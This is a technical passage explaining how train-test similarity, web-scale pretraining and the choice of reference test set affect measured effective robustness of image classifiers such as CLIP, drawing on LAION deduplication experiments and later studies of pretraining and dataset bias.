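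They could not inspect the Instagram training images, so they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a real shift for the network trained on them. ImageNet-21k provided an indirect check, because it comes from the same collection effort as ImageNet and pretraining on it hardly helped a ResNet-50 on renditions. Renditions in the Instagram data are therefore a plausible cause of that network's gain, but the comparison is loose because the Instagram network was also much larger and trained on almost 70 times as many extra images.

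One can reply that broad coverage is useful in itself. Someone who needs a classifier for cartoons has no reason to mind that it trained on cartoons, and adding them to the training data may well be the most dependable way to build one. The objection does not change relative robustness, τ, because whatever the reason, the Instagram network classifies 33 more of every 100 renditions correctly.

The objection does cast doubt on any prediction about other kinds of image. If the gain comes from coverage, we should expect it only for styles that were in the pretraining data, and outsiders cannot check which styles those were. Anyone claiming that pretraining taught the network to handle unfamiliar images in general would need to test it on kinds of image that the pretraining data lack.

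ImageNetV2 is less exposed to this problem because it contains ordinary photographs, as ImageNet does. Its images also come from Flickr, yet in the testbed, networks pretrained on Flickr images gained less on it than the Instagram versions of the same architectures. This suggests that familiarity with the source is not decisive, but the evidence is weak because the two groups also had different teacher networks.

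### Removing the training images closest to the tests

A more direct test is to delete the training images that closely resemble the test images and train again. Nobody outside the companies that hold the Instagram and JFT datasets can do this with them, but *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) did it with CLIP and the public LAION dataset.

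They used an existing CLIP model to turn each image into a list of numbers, and measured the similarity of two images as the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is close to 1 for near-copies. CLIP recognised 35% of the test sketches whose closest image in LAION, the training data, had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-copy there. This correlation doesn't show that similarity causes the higher accuracy, because a common type of sketch may be both easier to recognise and more likely to have a close match.

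So they changed the training data:

1. They removed duplicates from LAION, which left about 200 million images, and added the ImageNet training images with simple captions that named the class.
2. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and noted its similarity.
3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that.
4. They trained a new CLIP model on the remaining images and tested it without fine-tuning.

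After the deletions, no test image had a closer match in CLIP's training data than in ImageNet's. The table compares a model trained on all the images with a separate model for each test set.

| Test set | Test images with a near-copy in LAION | Training images deleted | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,553 of 50,889 | 8.3 million | 50.2 | 44.8 |
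| ImageNet-R | 297 of 30,000 | 5.7 million | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| ImageNetV2 | 24 of 10,000 | 0.27 million | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| ObjectNet | 0 of 18,574 | 0.27 million | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 5 of 7,500 | 0.14 million | 23.3 | 23.0 |

The largest loss was 5.4 points, on ImageNet-Sketch. But a standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy, about 68%, would score only about 14% on that test, so CLIP was about 36 points above the trend before the deletions and 31 points above it afterwards. The closest matches therefore account for roughly 15% of its advantage.

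The deletions made no visible difference on ImageNetV2, where ρ was +3.9 both before and after, measured against the logit line of Andreassen and colleagues. The near-copies could hardly have mattered anyway, because CLIP's accuracy would have fallen by only 0.24 points if, without them, it had got all 24 of the matching test images wrong.

The experiment rules out close matches as the main cause, but not broader familiarity. The training data still contained sketches of other objects, as well as sketches of the same objects whose similarity was just below the limit. For ImageNet-Sketch, about 8.9 million of the remaining LAION images came within 10% of the similarity limit, compared with about 131,000 ImageNet images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP may have combined what it learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs to recognise sketches of dogs.

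Another of their results supports this broader kind of familiarity. CLIP trained on only the 100 million LAION images most similar to the test sketches scored 50.2% on ImageNet-Sketch, slightly more than the 48.6% it reached with all 200 million. It scored 41.7% when trained on 100 million images that an existing deduplication method had chosen without regard to the tests.

The later experiment, which trained CLIP on LAION with all renditions filtered out, is consistent with this. CLIP did noticeably worse on renditions but was about as robust on natural photographs. It apparently has to be trained on renditions to do very well on them, though these do not have to be near-copies of the test images. Its advantage on new photographs does not seem to depend on having either renditions or near-copies in the training data.

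### Which test set to use as the reference

Familiarity with ImageNet's *original* test images can distort ρ too. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-copies of 1,336 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in ImageNet's own training set, but of only 70 in LAION. For ImageNetV2, the counts are 10 and 24. A model trained on ImageNet therefore has a small advantage on the original test set that it loses on ImageNetV2. If the model would have classified 76% of those 1,336 images correctly without the near-copies, they raise its ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.6 points. But ImageNet's training and original test images probably share other peculiarities, such as how people chose the photographs.

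The mathematical model of Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this advantage from familiarity with the test images. A model trained on web images lacks it, so the accuracy trend predicts too low an accuracy for that model on the new photographs, and ρ comes out too high.

In the LAION experiment, for example, adding ImageNet's training images, less than 1% of the total, raised CLIP's accuracy from 62.1% to 68.7% on ImageNet and from 54.2% to 59.7% on ImageNetV2. Measured against the logit line, ρ fell from +5.0 to +3.9, so CLIP looked less robust even though its accuracy rose on both test sets.

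In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that the choice of reference can reverse a comparison. They trained some models on ImageNet and some CLIP models on 15 million YFCC image-text pairs, then tested all of them on ImageNetV2. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when the reference was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly did when it was accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

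To address this, they used one reference test set for each training source. YFCC has no class labels, so they searched users' tags for the names of ImageNet classes and kept an image only if its tags matched exactly one class. They held out 50 images for each of 451 classes, 22,550 in total. They made a similar set of 20,400 images in 408 classes using LAION's captions.

If a model scores $a$ on the ImageNet reference set and $b$ on the web reference set, the predicted accuracy on the shifted images is

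$$\beta(a,b) = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}\bigl(w_a\,\mathrm{logit}(a) + w_b\,\mathrm{logit}(b) + c\bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{logit}^{-1}$ converts back to a percentage. Effective robustness is again the measured accuracy minus the prediction. The accuracy trend has become a plane instead of a line. Shi and colleagues fitted $w_a$, $w_b$ and $c$ by least squares to models trained on ImageNet, on web data and on mixtures of both. Without the mixtures, there would be few models between the two groups to show whether a single plane fits everything.

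An invented example shows how this resolves the contradiction. Let both weights be 0.5 and $c$ be −0.22. An ImageNet model scores 70% on ImageNet and 50% on the web set, while a web model scores 50% and 70%. The prediction is the same for both:

$$0.5 \times 0.847 + 0.5 \times 0 - 0.22 \approx 0.20, \quad \text{which corresponds to } 55\%.$$

Suppose both models do score 55% on the shifted images. Using only ImageNet accuracy as the reference, we would call the web model more robust because it reached 55% from a lower starting point, and using only the web set, we would call the ImageNet model more robust for the same reason. Using both reference sets, we get a ρ of zero for each model. A model that scored 70% on both reference sets would need more than 65% on the shifted images to have a positive ρ.

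### How much of CLIP's advantage remains

Where the differences between training sources are large, the plane fits real models much better than the line. Across 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or mixtures, ImageNet accuracy alone explains 21.6% of the variation on ImageNet-R, and the two references together explain 98.2%. A plane always fits at least as well as a line, but with so many models, one extra parameter would not produce a gain this large by chance. On ImageNetV2, the line explains 99.2% of the variation and the plane 99.9%.

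The table gives the average ρ with ImageNet as the only reference and with both ImageNet and LAION. These values are not comparable with other values for the same test sets, because Shi and colleagues fitted even the single-reference line to all 107 models. This is why their ImageNet models lie below that line.

| Models | ImageNetV2, one reference | ImageNetV2, two references | ImageNet-R, one reference | ImageNet-R, two references |
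|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | −1.2 | +0.1 | −9.5 | −0.5 |
| CLIP, 15 million LAION pairs or fewer | +1.4 | 0.0 | +9.5 | −0.7 |
| CLIP, 400 million LAION pairs | +4.7 | +0.4 | +39.8 | +7.5 |
| CLIP from LAION, fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.1 | +0.5 | −4.5 | +2.3 |
| The same, with averaged weights | +1.7 | +0.8 | +13.1 | +7.4 |

The models trained on 400 million pairs are the most demanding test, because Shi and colleagues downloaded them and did not use them to fit the plane. Their ρ falls almost to zero on ImageNetV2, by about four fifths on ImageNet-R, and from +38.9 to −1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch.

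Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP without fine-tuning is no more robust than standard classifiers. This is a fair reading of the ImageNetV2 results, but the results on renditions can be read differently. LAION contains sketches and paintings, so the reference set made from it probably does too. A model's score on that set then partly measures how well it recognises renditions, and controlling for the score removes the advantage that was to be explained. The method also assumes that LAION and ImageNet images are closer to each other than to sketches, which is doubtful because LAION contains near-copies of test sketches. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that test sets of renditions may no longer be a distribution shift for models trained on large web collections.

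A ρ of zero with two references means that a model's accuracy on the shifted images is predictable from its accuracy on both sources. The web images can still be useful, since someone choosing between two models to classify renditions would pick the one trained on LAION.

### Models pretrained elsewhere and fine-tuned on ImageNet

Unlike CLIP, most of the networks pretrained on Instagram or JFT were fine-tuned on ImageNet before their ρ was measured. They therefore share much of the advantage that standard models get on the ImageNet test set from training on ImageNet. This makes ImageNet accuracy a fairer reference for them than for a model that never trained on ImageNet.

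The results for the fine-tuned CLIP models support this. Adding a web reference raised their ρ on ImageNetV2 by 0.6 points, whether they were pretrained on LAION or YFCC. This is probably because fine-tuning raises accuracy more on ImageNet than on web images, so adding the web reference lowers their predicted accuracy. Their ρ values vary by nearly a point or more between models, so the increase doesn't prove that they are robust, but it does show that adding a second reference doesn't always erase a gain.

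Nobody has established whether the Instagram gain would also survive. Shi and colleagues tested no networks pretrained on Instagram, JFT or ImageNet-21k. Their method requires test images from every training source, so outsiders could apply it to ImageNet-21k, which is public, but not to JFT or the Instagram photographs.

The hashtag-trained networks may also lack some of the advantage that comes from familiarity with ImageNet's photographs. They made 30 passes through ImageNet during fine-tuning, while BiT-S made about 90 in training. If fewer passes leave a network less adapted to the peculiarities of those photographs, this could explain a small part of its ρ on ImageNetV2. Comparing networks fine-tuned for different lengths would not be enough to test this, because ρ could also fall with longer fine-tuning for other reasons.

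### Failures that pretraining can and cannot repair

If familiarity is part of the explanation, pretraining should help most with test images unlike those in the fine-tuning data. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue that it does in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. They distinguish poor extrapolation, where a model is tested on a kind of image missing from its fine-tuning data, from bias, where the fine-tuning data contain every kind of image but in misleading proportions.

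Their argument starts with logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results. Suppose it has to tell cats from dogs and is fine-tuned only on photographs taken in daylight. One feature measures darkness and is zero in all of these photographs. Training changes a weight only when its feature is non-zero, so the weight for darkness keeps its initial value. Pretraining can supply a sensible initial value, which helps with photographs taken at night.

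Now suppose that 90% of the cats in the fine-tuning data are indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. The classifier will learn to rely on the background, and it will end up with the same weight for it from any starting point. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove this in general. If $w_{\text{init}}$ are the initial weights and $\hat{w}$ the final ones, then

$$\hat{w} = w^{*} + \mathrm{proj}_{\perp}\, w_{\text{init}},$$

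where $w^{*}$ depends only on the fine-tuning data and $\mathrm{proj}_{\perp}$ keeps only the part of the initial weights that those data never touch. The proof requires a linear classifier, a loss that reaches a minimum and enough training to get there. Deep networks are not linear, so the result is a guide to what might happen in them.

To test the idea on networks, they made four altered versions of ImageNet. In the first two, the test images contained nothing new. One version had a colour tint that indicated the class in half of the training images but not in the test images, and the other swapped the frequencies of common and rare classes between training and test. In the third version, the test images had tints absent from training, and in the fourth they were upside down. Two pretrained vision transformers showed almost no effective robustness on the first two versions, where the training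 data were biased, but substantial effective robustness to new tints and upside-down images. Upside-down photographs are presumably rare in most pretraining data, so the gain on them is some of the better evidence that pretraining does more than provide coverage.

They also compared 78 models trained only on ImageNet with 55 models that were pretrained on other data and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The pretraining data included Instagram photographs and up to 2 billion image-text pairs. Some of the pretrained models were far above the trend on ImageNet-Sketch, but on ImageNetV2 the highest ρ was 1.80 points. The small gains in the 2020 testbed were therefore not specific to the few models available at the time.

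Next, they split each shifted test set into images that could have come from ImageNet and "new" images that could not. They trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from those in the shifted set, then used its confidence to estimate how likely each image was under each source. They counted an image as new if it was less than a fifth as likely under ImageNet as under the shifted set.

| Test set | Images that look like ImageNet | Images that look new | Where pretraining raised ρ |
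|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | Mainly on the new images |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | Mainly on the new images |
| ImageNetV2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | Very little on either group |

The contrast on sketches and renditions remained when the new images were weighted to make both groups equally difficult. But with only 162 images in a group, the 95% margin of error on a single model's score is almost 8 points at 50% accuracy, and testing more models on the same images does little to reduce the error the models share.

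The classifier put four fifths of the ImageNetV2 images in the new group, yet Cohen-Wang and colleagues found it difficult to see a difference between the groups, so it must have relied on something that people hardly notice. The researchers suspect that ImageNetV2 contains harder images rather than new kinds of image, which would explain why pretraining helps so little on it.

The test images are new compared with ImageNet, but not necessarily compared with the pretraining data. The models may have learned to extrapolate from photographs to sketches, or they may have trained on sketches before fine-tuning. The results on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R fit both explanations. The two are easier to tell apart when the pretraining data are public, because researchers can search the data for images that resemble the shifted ones. They can do this for CNS-Bench (2025), a benchmark with gradually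 increasing shifts on which ImageNet-21k pretraining helped.

Pretraining on more images is unlikely to remove a bias that fine-tuning puts back. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. A classifier trained to recognise blond hair can therefore use gender as a shortcut, and it does badly on blond men. The effective robustness of a CLIP model fine-tuned on CelebA was hardly higher than that of models trained from scratch.

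Cohen-Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same CLIP model on just 64 images: photographs of women, each paired with a copy in which an image editor had changed only the hair colour. This choice of images removed the bias. The model was accurate overall and much more robust, and it also worked on men, although the fine-tuning data included none. Pretraining made the small dataset sufficient, since models trained from scratch on such pairs needed many more images to become similarly accurate.

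Familiarity from pretraining can also do harm. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Salman and colleagues tested a model pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which does not. Adding a tennis ball to a test image often misled this model, but a model trained only on CIFAR-10 was not particularly sensitive to it.
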